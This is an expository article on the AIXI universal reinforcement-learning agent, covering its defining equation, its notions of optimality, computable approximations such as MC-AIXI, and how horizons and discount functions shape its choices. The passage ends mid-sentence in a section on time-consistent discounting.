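# AIXI as a model of decision-making: choosing by the expected sum of all future rewards

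## The AIXI agent and the rule by which it chooses

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns from numerical rewards instead of instructions. At the start, it assumes only that some computer program could simulate the world it acts in. It treats every such program as a possible description of that world and gives shorter programs more weight. At each moment, it takes the action with the highest expected sum of rewards over its whole future.

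No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) compare AIXI's role to that of the minimax principle in decision theory, because AIXI defines the best behaviour for an agent with unlimited computing power. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), which stands for the agent's starting belief about the world. That belief comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. The planning half is older and more ordinary, and it is easiest to follow when the agent already knows the probabilities that govern its world.

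### The cycle of action, observation and reward

Time is divided into discrete steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, which could be anything from a single bit to a camera image, and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and in the theory an agent is just its policy. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward for every history and action.

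The reward arrives through the same channel as the observation, so what the agent pursues depends on its environment and not on its design. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) justifies this on the practical grounds that people will eventually be the agent's environment and want to dictate what counts as good. Changing the conditions under which rewards appear gives the same agent a different task, such as playing chess, driving a car or predicting a sequence.

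The only structural restriction on an environment is that an action cannot affect anything that came before it. An environment may otherwise depend on the entire past, change its behaviour over time, or contain other players. Most theory in reinforcement learning assumes much more, usually that the next response depends only on some current state that the agent can observe. Hutter drops this assumption by treating the whole history as the state, so no state ever occurs twice. He considers an agent that exchanges about 2^16 bits with its environment per step and lives for about 2^32 steps, while a single step has about 2^65536 possible combinations of action and response. Such an agent can never return to an earlier situation and try something else, so it has to learn by generalising.

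### Choosing when the odds are known

Suppose first that the agent knows the true environment, which Hutter writes as μ (mu). He calls the agent for this case AI-mu. It lives for *m* time steps, and the value of a policy π is the expected sum of the rewards it collects in that time:

$$V_\mu^\pi=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1+r_2+\dots+r_m\,]$$

Every reward counts equally, no matter when it comes. A discount function can make later rewards count for less, but the basic definition doesn't include one. AI-mu follows the policy with the highest value.

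AIXI maximises the sum of all future rewards because the next reward alone can be a poor guide. Hutter illustrates this with a series of chess games in which each time step is one move and the agent gets a reward of 1 only when it wins a game. An agent that looks only at the next reward has no reason to prefer one opening to another. Small rewards for captured pieces hardly help, because an agent that takes whatever it can on the next move still plays very badly. An agent that maximises the sum tries to win as many games as possible, and so also to win them quickly.

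One could find the best policy by listing every policy and comparing their values. With finitely many actions and responses the list is finite, but it grows very quickly. With two actions, two possible responses and a lifetime of ten steps, the agent can face 1,023 different situations (one at the first step, two at the second, four at the third and so on), so there are 2^1023 policies. Working backwards from the last step takes far less computation, because the tree of possible futures has only 4^10 end points, about a million.

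The backward method goes like this. At the last step the best action is simply the one with the highest expected reward. At the step before, each action has an immediate reward and leads to a situation whose worth the agent has just worked out, so it adds the two and averages over the possible responses. It then picks the action with the best average, and repeats this until it reaches the present. In symbols, with *h* for the history and *V(h)* for the best expected sum still obtainable after it:

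$$V(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{o,r}\mu(o,r\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r+V(h\,a\,o\,r)\,\bigr]$$

After step *m* there is nothing left to collect, so *V* is 0 there.

The formula alternates between taking the best action and averaging over responses because the agent controls its actions but not the responses. The agent picks its second action after it has seen the first response, so the choice of a best second action has to sit inside the average over first responses. Moving all the choices to the front would describe an agent that commits to a fixed list of actions without using the responses, while moving them all to the back would describe one that knows how every chance event turns out before it acts. The alternating form is called expectimax, and programmers use it for games with dice such as backgammon. Hutter proves that it picks the same actions as a search through all policies.

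AI-mu is optimal in the sense that no policy has a higher expected sum of rewards. But an agent can follow it only if it already has the right μ.

### Odds for an unknown world

Solomonoff's answer starts from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The machine runs a program whose bits are chosen by fair coin flips. A given program of ℓ bits has probability 2^−ℓ, so a given 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024 and a given 20-bit program about one in a million. The probability that the output begins with some string is the sum of these probabilities over all programs whose output begins with that string. Regular strings have short programs, so they get much higher probability than patternless ones.

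Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest. Weighting by program length is consistent with both principles, because every program that fits the evidence keeps some weight and the short ones keep most of it. The length of the shortest program for an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*.

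To turn a theory of prediction into one for agents, Hutter lets the programs read the agent's actions and print observations and rewards. Each program *q* is now a candidate environment with weight 2^−ℓ(q), and the whole collection is the universal prior. (The resulting probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing; that technicality turns out to bear on how the agent treats its own end.)

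Learning then needs no separate mechanism. After each step, the agent eliminates every program that, given the actions taken, would have printed something other than what the agent received. The remaining programs keep their weights. In an equivalent version, the candidates are environments that give probabilities, each with initial weight 2^−K. The agent updates these weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's initial weight by the probability it assigned to the history and then rescaling.

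This kind of learning is fast when measured by the expected squared gap between the prior's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all time steps. Veness and colleagues prove, adapting an argument of Hutter's, that this sum never exceeds *K*(μ) times the natural logarithm of 2, where *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true environment. If that length is 1,000 bits, the sum stays below about 693 however long the agent runs, so the gaps must eventually shrink towards zero. The bound holds for any sequence of actions.

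However, predicting well does not ensure acting well, as Hutter (2000) recognized in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. The predictions converge along the path the agent takes. To choose an action, the agent also needs good predictions for the paths it rejects, which the theorem does not guarantee.

### The equation

Putting the universal prior where AI-mu has the true environment gives AIXI. At time step *t*, with lifetime *m*, it takes the action

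$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[\,r_t+\cdots+r_m\,\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The line is easiest to read from right to left. The rightmost part is a sum over programs. *U* is the universal machine, and the condition under the sum includes a program *q* only if, given the complete list of actions from the first step to the last, it outputs exactly the matching list of observations and rewards. Part of each list is the real history and the rest is a hypothetical future. AIXI updates on its experience by excluding programs that fail to reproduce the real history. The sum gives the weight of one particular future.

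The next term, in brackets, is the total reward in that future. The sum starts at *r_t* rather than *r_1* because nothing the agent does now can change rewards it has already received. It includes no powers, thresholds or penalties for unevenness, so two futures with the same total are equally good, however the rewards are distributed within them.

The sums and maxima to the left of the bracket alternate as they do in AI-mu. The calculation averages over the last response, takes the best last action, averages over the response before it, and so on back to the present. The "arg max" at the far left gives the action that achieves the maximum, not the maximum itself. The weights in the equation don't add up to 1, but this doesn't affect the choice, because dividing them all by the same constant would change every action's score in the same proportion.

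Hutter describes the theory as free of adjustable parameters, which is nearly right, but someone must still choose the machine *U*, which fixes how long each program is, and the lifetime *m*. Later work often replaces the lifetime with a discount function. For example, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as maximising the expected discounted sum of rewards under the universal distribution. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that tasks without a fixed end have no uniquely correct way to weigh near rewards against distant ones, so somebody has to pick one.

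### Two steps by hand

In a toy example of the rule, the agent acts for two steps and can go Left or Right. It considers only two programs. Environment E is a 2-bit program with weight 1/4, and environment F is a 3-bit program with weight 1/8. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The agent sees only its rewards, which are as follows.

| First action | Second action | Rewards in E | Rewards in F |
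|---|---|---|---|
| Left | either | 0.6, then 0.3 | 0.6, then 0.3 |
| Right | Left | 0.3, then 1.0 | 0, then 0 |
| Right | Right | 0.3, then 0 | 0, then 0.9 |

Going Left gives an immediate reward of 0.6 in either environment. Going Right gives 0.3 in E and nothing in F, so its expected first reward is 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. An agent with a lifetime of one step would go Left.

When the agent has two steps, it works backwards from the second. If it goes Left first, it gets 0.6 and then 0.3 whatever it does next, for a total of 0.9. If it goes Right first, its best second action depends on the first reward. If that reward is 0.3, the agent can rule out F, the best second action is Left, and the total is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. If the reward is 0, it can rule out E, the best second action is Right, and the total is 0.9. The expected total for going Right first is 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.9, or about 1.17. AIXI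 therefore goes Right, giving up a sure 0.6 on the first step for an expected 0.2, because the expected total is larger.

Right also scores higher with the raw weights. Its score is 1/4 × 1.3 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.4375, and Left's is 3/8 × 0.9 = 0.3375.

The example also shows why the alternation matters. Right is the better first action only because the agent can choose its second action after seeing the first reward. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, Right followed by Left would have an expected total of about 0.87 and Right followed by Right would have 0.5, both less than the 0.9 from Left.

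### In what sense AIXI is optimal

By construction, AIXI has the highest average value of any policy across all computable environments, with each environment weighted by the prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Another policy may still collect more reward in a particular environment, including the one AIXI is in.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence in 2007. Their informal starting point was that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

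$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

where *w* is the weight of environment ν and *V* is the value of the policy there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Apart from the scaling, 0.4375 and 0.3375 are scores of this kind for a universe with only two environments in it. AIXI has the top score by definition. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, add some facts about the scale. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the sum always includes an environment that pays 1 forever and another that pays 0 forever. The lowest score is as hard to get as the highest, since an agent that minimises reward has the same problem to solve with the numbers turned upside down. And ordinary computable policies can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes: a table of AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps is enough, if rewards after step *k* carry little weight. The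 table exists in the mathematical sense, though nobody could fill it in.

The average depends on weights that vary with the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This hardly matters for pure prediction, since translating between two machines takes a fixed number of bits and so changes the error bound only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that agents have no such guarantee. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured using another, and for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine that rates it as almost maximally intelligent. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single agents, but also warns that a bad prior can mislead it permanently.

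Pareto optimality involves no weights, but it is too weak to solve the problem. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property, and in 2003 he called it a necessary condition for any agent that aims to be optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments.

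To dominate any policy, however foolish, a challenger must choose a different action from it after some history. But there is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that makes the foolish policy's move, and 0 forever to any other. The challenger does worse in this environment, so no policy dominates another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the environment needs only finitely many states, so the criterion has the same problem even with much smaller classes of environments.

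Two examples from Hutter's 2003 article show why, for the most part, no other agent could guarantee more than AIXI does. In one of them, the agent's first action leads either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever, and the agent has no way to know which action leads to which. An informed agent collects *m*, but any uninformed policy collects nothing in one of the two versions of this world.

The other example has *N* possible actions, only one of which ever gives a reward. An agent can only try them in some order, and in the worst case it fails *N* − 1 times. If it takes 20 bits to single out the right action, that is about a million failures. A predictor facing a 20-bit secret makes only on the order of 20 errors, because it sees the right answer after each wrong guess, while an agent learns only that its action was wrong. Good guarantees for predictors therefore don't carry over to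 agents, and Hutter fairly says that AIXI can't be blamed for failing at what no policy could do.

### What a computer can do instead

The sum over programs is the obstacle to computing AIXI's choice. Finding out which programs reproduce the history would require running them all, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever print another symbol.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how incomputable AIXI is, using limit computability as the dividing line. A quantity is limit computable if some program keeps giving provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be a useful guide for practical work. Under Hutter's original definition of value, AIXI with an endless future and discounted rewards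 is not limit computable.

Ties are one reason AIXI is not limit computable with an endless future. A program can approximate the values of two actions ever more closely, but if the values are exactly equal, the approximations may keep switching order forever, and the program's provisional choice may keep switching too. The other reason is that the original definition, for an endless future, counts only futures in which the agent survives forever, which is even harder to establish. Ties stop mattering if the agent accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best, and the survival condition disappears if the value is computed by the step-by-step recursion. With both changes, the agent is limit computable even with an endless future.

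Hutter proposed AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, along with AIXI itself. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* units of time per step. Each program has to output an action and an estimate of future reward. Without a further check, a program that output enormous estimates would always be chosen, so AIXItl first searches all possible proofs up to a set length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate. At each time step, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

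Judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as every program within the limits that has such a proof. Each step takes computing time of the order of *t* × 2^*l*. With programs of just 100 bits, that means about 10^30 runs for a single action, and the search for proofs beforehand takes even longer. Hutter also concedes that some programs may act well but have no proof of reasonable length to support their estimates, and AIXItl would exclude them.

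Veness and colleagues gave up the guarantee to build an agent that could actually run. The agent, usually known as MC-AIXI, approximates each half of the equation. For planning, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of the possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones. For learning, it replaces the class of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next bit from the most recent bits (at most 96 in the tests), again giving more weight to simpler models. The agent looked between 2 and 12 steps ahead. Planning over so few steps could not be relied on to find worthwhile experiments, so the researchers also made the agent take random actions while it learned.

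"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" tests an approximate version of AIXI on nine small games without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other gives 10, and listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. Opening the better door has an expected reward of −6.5 after one report and about +6.7 after two reports that agree, so the agent does better by listening first.

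MC-AIXI matched or beat two rival learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever the researchers compared them, and came close to optimal play on eight of the nine games. Nobody knows the optimal policy for the ninth, a version of Pacman. A four-cell maze took 5,000 steps of experience and a tenth of a second of computing per move. Noughts and crosses against a random opponent took 500,000 steps and about four seconds per move, and a three-card version of poker took five million steps. These are modest games that took a great deal of experience, but the same program learned all of them on an ordinary workstation of the time.

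*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes an agent called AIQI that does not use a model of the environment. It works directly with the return over the next *H* steps, rounded down to one of *M* levels, so the rounding error is always below 1/*M*.

AIXI's most prominent use in 2026 is as an upper bound. Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes both Legg and Hutter, place it at the far end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence, measured by the Legg–Hutter score. Real systems can approach that end only from below. The group grants that this theory is not the main driver of current progress in AI. They also hold that AIXI, as a learning algorithm, should be compared with a model's architecture together with its training method, and that a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. Even then, a specialised system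 may do better on a particular benchmark, and AIXI is certain to outperform it only as the range of tasks widens.

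## How far ahead the sum reaches: horizons and discount functions

AIXI's equation contains a last time step, *m*, which somebody has to choose. Without *m* the equation would be simpler, but the agent would add up rewards for ever, and the total would usually be infinite. The total is infinite for an agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step, for one that gets 0.5 at every step, and for one that gets nothing for a million steps and 1 at every step after that, so a rule that picks the largest total can't rank these three futures.

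### Letting the lifetime grow without limit

An agent can avoid infinite totals by considering only finite lifetimes. For any finite lifetime *m*, an agent that knows its environment has a best next action. If that action is the same for all large *m*, it seems reasonable to call it the best action for an endless life. If the best action keeps changing as *m* grows, Hutter's extension of this idea lets the agent take any action that is best for arbitrarily large *m*. At least one such action always exists when the number of possible actions is finite.

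He then gave an example, headed "Immortal agents are lazy", in which this rule leads to the worst possible behaviour. At each step the agent either works, for a reward of 0, or takes a holiday, for a reward of 1 if it has earned the time off. Working *s* steps in a row earns *s*² steps of holiday.

Suppose the agent lives for 110 steps, and every *s* consecutive steps of work allow it *s*² steps of holiday, each with a reward of 1. Its best plan is to work for 10 steps and then take 100 steps of holiday, for a total reward of 100. If it alternates between two steps of work and four of holiday, it collects only 72, because shorter stretches of work give less holiday per step worked. In general, the best plan for a lifetime of *m* steps is to work for the first *s* steps, where *s* + *s*² = *m*. An agent with 10,100 steps works for 100 of them, and an agent with 1,001,000 steps works for 1,000.

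These plans are all sensible, and work takes up a smaller share of life as life gets longer. But the number of steps spent working grows without limit. At step 500, the agent should still be working if its lifetime is at least 250,500 steps, and every other step has its own threshold. An agent with an endless life therefore works at every step and collects nothing, when stopping at any point would have been better. This agent knows the rule from the start, so ignorance isn't the cause. Hutter expects that AIXI would discover the rule after some experimenting and then behave the same way.

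*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a simpler example. The agent gets a single reward of (*k* − 1)/*k* if it first takes a certain action at step *k*, and nothing before then. The reward rises the longer the agent waits, from 0.5 at step 2 to 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. An agent with a lifetime of *m* steps therefore waits until the last one, but if there is no last step, it waits for ever and gets nothing.

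Here the total never exceeds 1, but no best policy exists, because the agent can improve on any waiting time by waiting one step longer, while waiting for ever is worst of all. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* excludes such cases. It describes a version of AIXI that maximises a utility function over whole histories, without discounting, and it requires this function to be continuous so that an optimal policy exists. Roughly, continuity means that two histories have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. The waiting example violates this because a future in which the agent waits a million steps and then stops is identical to endless waiting for those million steps, yet it is worth almost 1 and endless waiting is worth 0.

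### Weights with a finite sum

The usual remedy is to multiply the reward at each time step by a weight, and to choose weights that add up to a finite number. This list of weights is the discount function. With γ_k (gamma) for the weight of step *k*, the value at time step *t* is

$$V_t=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\Bigr],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

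Γ_t is the total weight of the current step and all later ones. Dividing the sum by Γ_t gives a weighted average between 0 and 1 and doesn't change which action is best.

A finite sum of weights solves both problems. The weighted sum of rewards is finite because no reward exceeds 1. What happens from step *n* onwards can change this sum by at most Γ_n, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the sum is continuous. Leike and Hutter rely on a theorem that an optimal policy then exists in every environment if the sets of possible actions, observations and rewards are all finite.

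The weights also determine how far ahead the agent looks. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps *h* after which at most a fraction ε of the weight remains, so that Γ_{t+h} ≤ ε Γ_t. An agent that plans only *h* steps ahead misjudges the value of a policy by at most ε. If ε is 1%, the horizon contains 99% of the weight. Hutter's 2006 article uses a much shorter horizon, which contains half of the weight.

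An example in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) shows how much the choice of horizon matters. One agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 at every step. Another averages only 0.2 for 80 steps while it tries things out, then gets 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps, the steady agent has a total of 90 and the slow starter has 36. The slow starter catches up at step 640, and after 1,000 steps it leads by 936 to 900. The table gives the effective horizon for several discount functions, along with the value of a slow start that begins at the present step. The steady agent's rewards are worth 0.90 in every row.

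| Discount function | Steps with half the weight | Steps with 99% of the weight | Value of the slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of 1,000, at step 1 | 500 | 990 | 0.94 |
| Lifetime of 1,000, at step 901 | 50 | 99 | 0.36 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 7 | 44 | 0.20 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 69 | 459 | 0.56 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.94 |
| Power, exponent 2, at age 10 | 10 | about 940 | 0.28 |
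| Power, exponent 2, at age 1,000 | 1,000 | about 99,000 | 0.94 |

A fixed lifetime gives every step up to *m* a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0. If people know how long the agent will run, this is the right choice, because the agent then maximises exactly the reward it can collect. Usually they don't know, and Hutter notes that how long they are willing to run an agent often depends on how good its output is. A fixed lifetime also makes the agent indifferent between early and late rewards, which is why it waits until the last possible step in the waiting example. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) adds that a fixed lifetime makes it meaningless to ask how well the agent does in the long run, which is what much of the theory of learning agents is about.

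### Geometric discounting

Geometric discounting gives step *k* the weight γ^k, where γ is now a single number between 0 and 1, so each extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Legg and Hutter calculate that with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. The remaining weight at step *t* is γ^t/(1 − γ), and the effective horizon is log ε / log γ, rounded up. The horizon doesn't depend on *t*, so the agent looks equally far ahead at every step. A common rule of thumb puts the horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which covers nearly two thirds of the remaining weight. This gives 10, 100 and 1,000 steps for the three values of γ in the table.

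Geometric weights can be interpreted as chances of survival. Suppose an agent doesn't care when its rewards come, but survives each step only with probability γ. It survives to collect a reward *k* steps ahead with probability γ^k, so its expected total equals the discounted sum of an agent that can't die. With γ = 0.99, it has a 1% chance of dying at each step and lasts about 100 steps on average. This justifies geometric weights only if the risk is the same at every step and the agent can't affect it. Lattimore and Hutter also mention a financial interpretation, in which the weights represent a fixed rate of interest.

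Geometric discounting gives the waiting example a best policy. With γ = 0.9, the agent acts at step 4 and gets 0.75, and with γ = 0.999, it acts at step 32 and gets about 0.97. The wait grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a γ extremely close to 1 brings back the problem with infinite lifetimes, as Hutter warned.

The main objection is that γ fixes a time scale just as *m* did. Legg and Hutter argue that no fixed horizon is acceptable for a universal agent, because there is always a task that needs a longer one. Looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. The agent can lose a lot of reward as a result. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 gets 0.1 at every step, but could instead go 22 steps with no reward and then get 1 at every step for ever. It would refuse, because it values that option the same as a constant reward of 0.098 per step.

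Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested how γ affects an agent that knows its environment. At each step the agent could take an immediate reward of 4, which sent it back to the start, or move along a chain that gave no reward until the sixth move, which gave 1,000. Each run lasted 200 steps. With γ at 0.4 or below, the agent always took the 4 and ended with a total of 792. At 0.6 or above, it always followed the chain and ended with 33,000. At 0.5 it switched between the two, probably because its Monte Carlo tree search couldn't distinguish two options of nearly equal value. The environment was built to produce such a contrast, but the result shows that an agent with perfect knowledge can miss almost all the available reward because of its discount function alone.

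A bounded horizon makes some results easier to prove. *A Model-Free Universal AI* extends its results on the agent AIQI from geometric discounting to any discount function that falls faster than a geometric one. The effective horizon of these functions has an upper limit at all ages. Power discounting falls too slowly to be included. For the general notion of a time-consistent discount sequence, the paper cites the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024).

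### Horizons that grow with age

Power discounting gives step *k* the weight *k*^(−β), where β is greater than 1. If β is 2, the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the weights from step *t* onward add up to about 1/*t*. By step 2*t* the remaining total is half as large, so half of the weight lies in the next *t* steps, and the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

The ratio between one weight and the next shows the same thing. At age 10, the next step counts for 0.83 times as much as the present one, and at age 1,000 for 0.998 times as much. Over a short period the agent resembles one with geometric discounting, but its γ rises towards 1 as it ages. Each weight belongs to a time step rather than a delay, so the growing horizon doesn't make the agent go back on its plans.

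Power discounting is attractive because nobody has to choose a number of steps in advance. Hutter has the impression, though he gives no data, that people aged *k* years rarely plan more than about *k* years ahead. Somebody still has to make an arbitrary choice of exponent, but this sets the horizon as a multiple of the agent's age, and that multiple doesn't depend on the unit of time. With an exponent of 1.5, half of the weight lies within the next stretch of time equal to three times the agent's age. With an exponent of 3, the stretch is about 0.4 times its age.

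One drawback is that a young agent is very short-sighted. At the first step, with an exponent of 2, the first reward carries 61% of the total weight. Such an agent would prefer the steady stream in the table to the slow start until it was about 560 steps old.

Old agents have the opposite difficulty, because they must plan over increasingly long stretches with increasingly small weights. Lamont and colleagues had to sample 100,000 futures per decision for power discounting, ten times as many as for geometric discounting, and cut the search depth from 10 steps to 7. Otherwise the planner's bonus for trying new branches would have outweighed the small differences in value.

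*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), which develops methods for general discount functions, addresses a similar problem. Its analysis of tasks without an end requires the ratio between successive weights to settle at a number below 1, and it suggests capping the ratio where it would otherwise approach 1. With power discounting and an exponent of 2, a cap of 0.99 would take effect at about age 200. From then on the agent would discount geometrically, and its horizon would stop growing.

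Weights can also fall more slowly than any power discount allows and still have a finite sum. In the 2006 article, Hutter lists 1/(*k* ln² *k*), which at age *k* puts half of the remaining weight within roughly the next *k*² steps, or about a million steps at age 1,000. Cutting the sum off at step *k*² is a different method. It uses a moving limit, which can produce very poor policies, as Hutter noted in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*.

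In 2003, Hutter thought that a horizon proportional to age might meet every practical need, but he was uncomfortable with building even that limit into a universal theory. He preferred what he called the universal discount:

$$\gamma_k=2^{-K(k)}$$

*K*(*k*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *k*, the length of its shortest program. These weights have a finite sum for the same reason that program weights in the universal prior do. Most large numbers have no short description, so most distant steps get very little weight. But some enormous numbers have short descriptions. For example, 2^(2^16) has nearly 20,000 digits but takes only a few symbols to write, so the step with that number gets far more weight than most steps that distant. However old the agent is, simple numbers vastly larger than its age still lie ahead, so its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

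Hutter defends the universal discount by arguing that it can imitate the others. If the people who provide the rewards want the agent to be less far-sighted, they can make later rewards smaller. But if an agent's weights had already shrunk too far, they couldn't raise later rewards enough to compensate, because no reward can exceed 1.

The weights of the universal discount jump up and down, however, so a step with a round number can count for more than the step before it. No program can compute the weights exactly, but a program can approximate them from below, and Leike and Hutter's results on the computability of AIXI require only that. The weights depend on the same universal machine as the prior, so choosing the machine also sets the horizon.

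### Totals without weights, and averages

Legg and Hutter point out that discounting does two jobs. It keeps the sum finite, and it expresses a preference about when rewards should come. They propose to leave both jobs to the environment, by considering only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The value is then the plain expected sum:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\Bigr]\le 1$$

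Such an environment might give rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or a single reward of 1 after a million steps. The agent has no horizon of its own, because a reward of a given size counts the same whenever it comes.

This rules out any environment that gives a fixed reward forever, including both streams in the table. Someone could scale the rewards down to fit, but deciding how fast to shrink them would again mean choosing a discount function. Lattimore and Hutter still find the approach elegant, because an environment can express far more complicated preferences about time than a list of weights can. They also see a practical advantage in weights, which let whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

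A limit on the total reward also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. In the waiting example, the agent receives a single reward below 1, so the total stays within the limit, but there is no best policy. This matters little for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which only needs a finite total to score a given agent, but AIXI has to find a maximum. Lattimore and Hutter therefore use a stronger condition for undiscounted sums. The expected reward that any policy could still collect after step *t* has to shrink towards zero as *t* grows. The waiting example doesn't meet this condition, because a reward of almost 1 is still available however long the agent has waited.

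Another way to do without weights is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless life:

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_m}{m}$$

By this measure, the slow start in the table is worth 1.0 and beats the steady stream. It would still win if its initial bad stretch lasted a billion steps instead of 80, because no finite stretch affects the average. An agent that acted at random for a billion steps and then optimally would often have the same long-run average as one that acted optimally from the start. Hutter rejected the average because it never gives the agent a reason to start acting well now.

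The average may also fail to exist. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight steps and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The average so far swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. When two policies have equal averages, a refinement called the differential gain measures how far ahead one is of the other. Hutter objects that this quantity may not converge either, except in restricted kinds of environments.

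In 2006, Hutter compared the average reward over an agent's whole life with the discounted value of its future as it grows older. He proved that if both converge, their limits are equal. This holds for any sequence of rewards and any summable weights that never increase from one step to the next. The theorem does not cover the universal discount, because its weights sometimes increase.

With power discounting, the discounted value converges if and only if the average reward does. Geometric discounting doesn't guarantee this. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average converges to 0.5, but an agent with γ = 0.9 values its future at about 0.53 before each reward of 1 and 0.47 before each 0, no matter how old it gets. Hutter took this result as a point in favour of power discounting and recommended weights of 1/*k*².

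### How much depends on the choice

The choice of horizon matters, since changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reverses the preference between the two streams in the table. Hutter wrote in 2003 that it was the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI, but Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that much also depends on the choice of universal machine.

Hutter favoured the universal discount in 2003 and weights of 1/*k*² in 2006. In 2007, he and Legg replaced the weights with a limit on total reward. According to Lamont and colleagues, geometric discounting remains the most common choice outside this line of work, because it is simple and always gives a finite value.

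In 2003, Hutter also left open whether the trouble with endless lives arises only in unusual environments. He suspected, but had no proof, that letting the lifetime grow without limit gives the right behaviour in a broad class of environments he called weakly separable. The holiday example may lie outside this class, because its rewards can depend on work the agent did arbitrarily long ago.

Hutter was unsure whether the exact horizon matters little, as long as it is very large and simple to describe (such as 2^(2^16) steps), or whether it would turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system. His later waiting example suggests that a huge lifetime can cause problems. With 2^(2^16) steps to live, the agent would turn down a reward of 0.99 at step 100 and wait until the last step to gain less than 0.01 more.

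## Whether the agent keeps to its own plan

An agent that waits until the last of its 2^(2^16) steps to gain slightly more reward is at least following its original plan. Other agents drop a plan after a few steps, even though they have learned nothing new, because the weights they give future rewards have shifted. A time-consistent agent never does this. It can still react to what it learns, because its plan already includes a response to every possible history.

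Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced the problem to weighting future rewards by how far away they are rather than by their date. The weight he gives to drinking champagne next 26 September might depend on the date, because it is his birthday, or on how far away it is. Only a weight that depends on how far away the day is will change as the day approaches, and the best plan can change with it.

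### The condition on the weights

Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a different list of weights at every step. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at step *k* gives to the reward at step *t*. The weights are time consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best by one step's weights are also best by any other step's. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds if and only if each later list is a positive multiple of the first:

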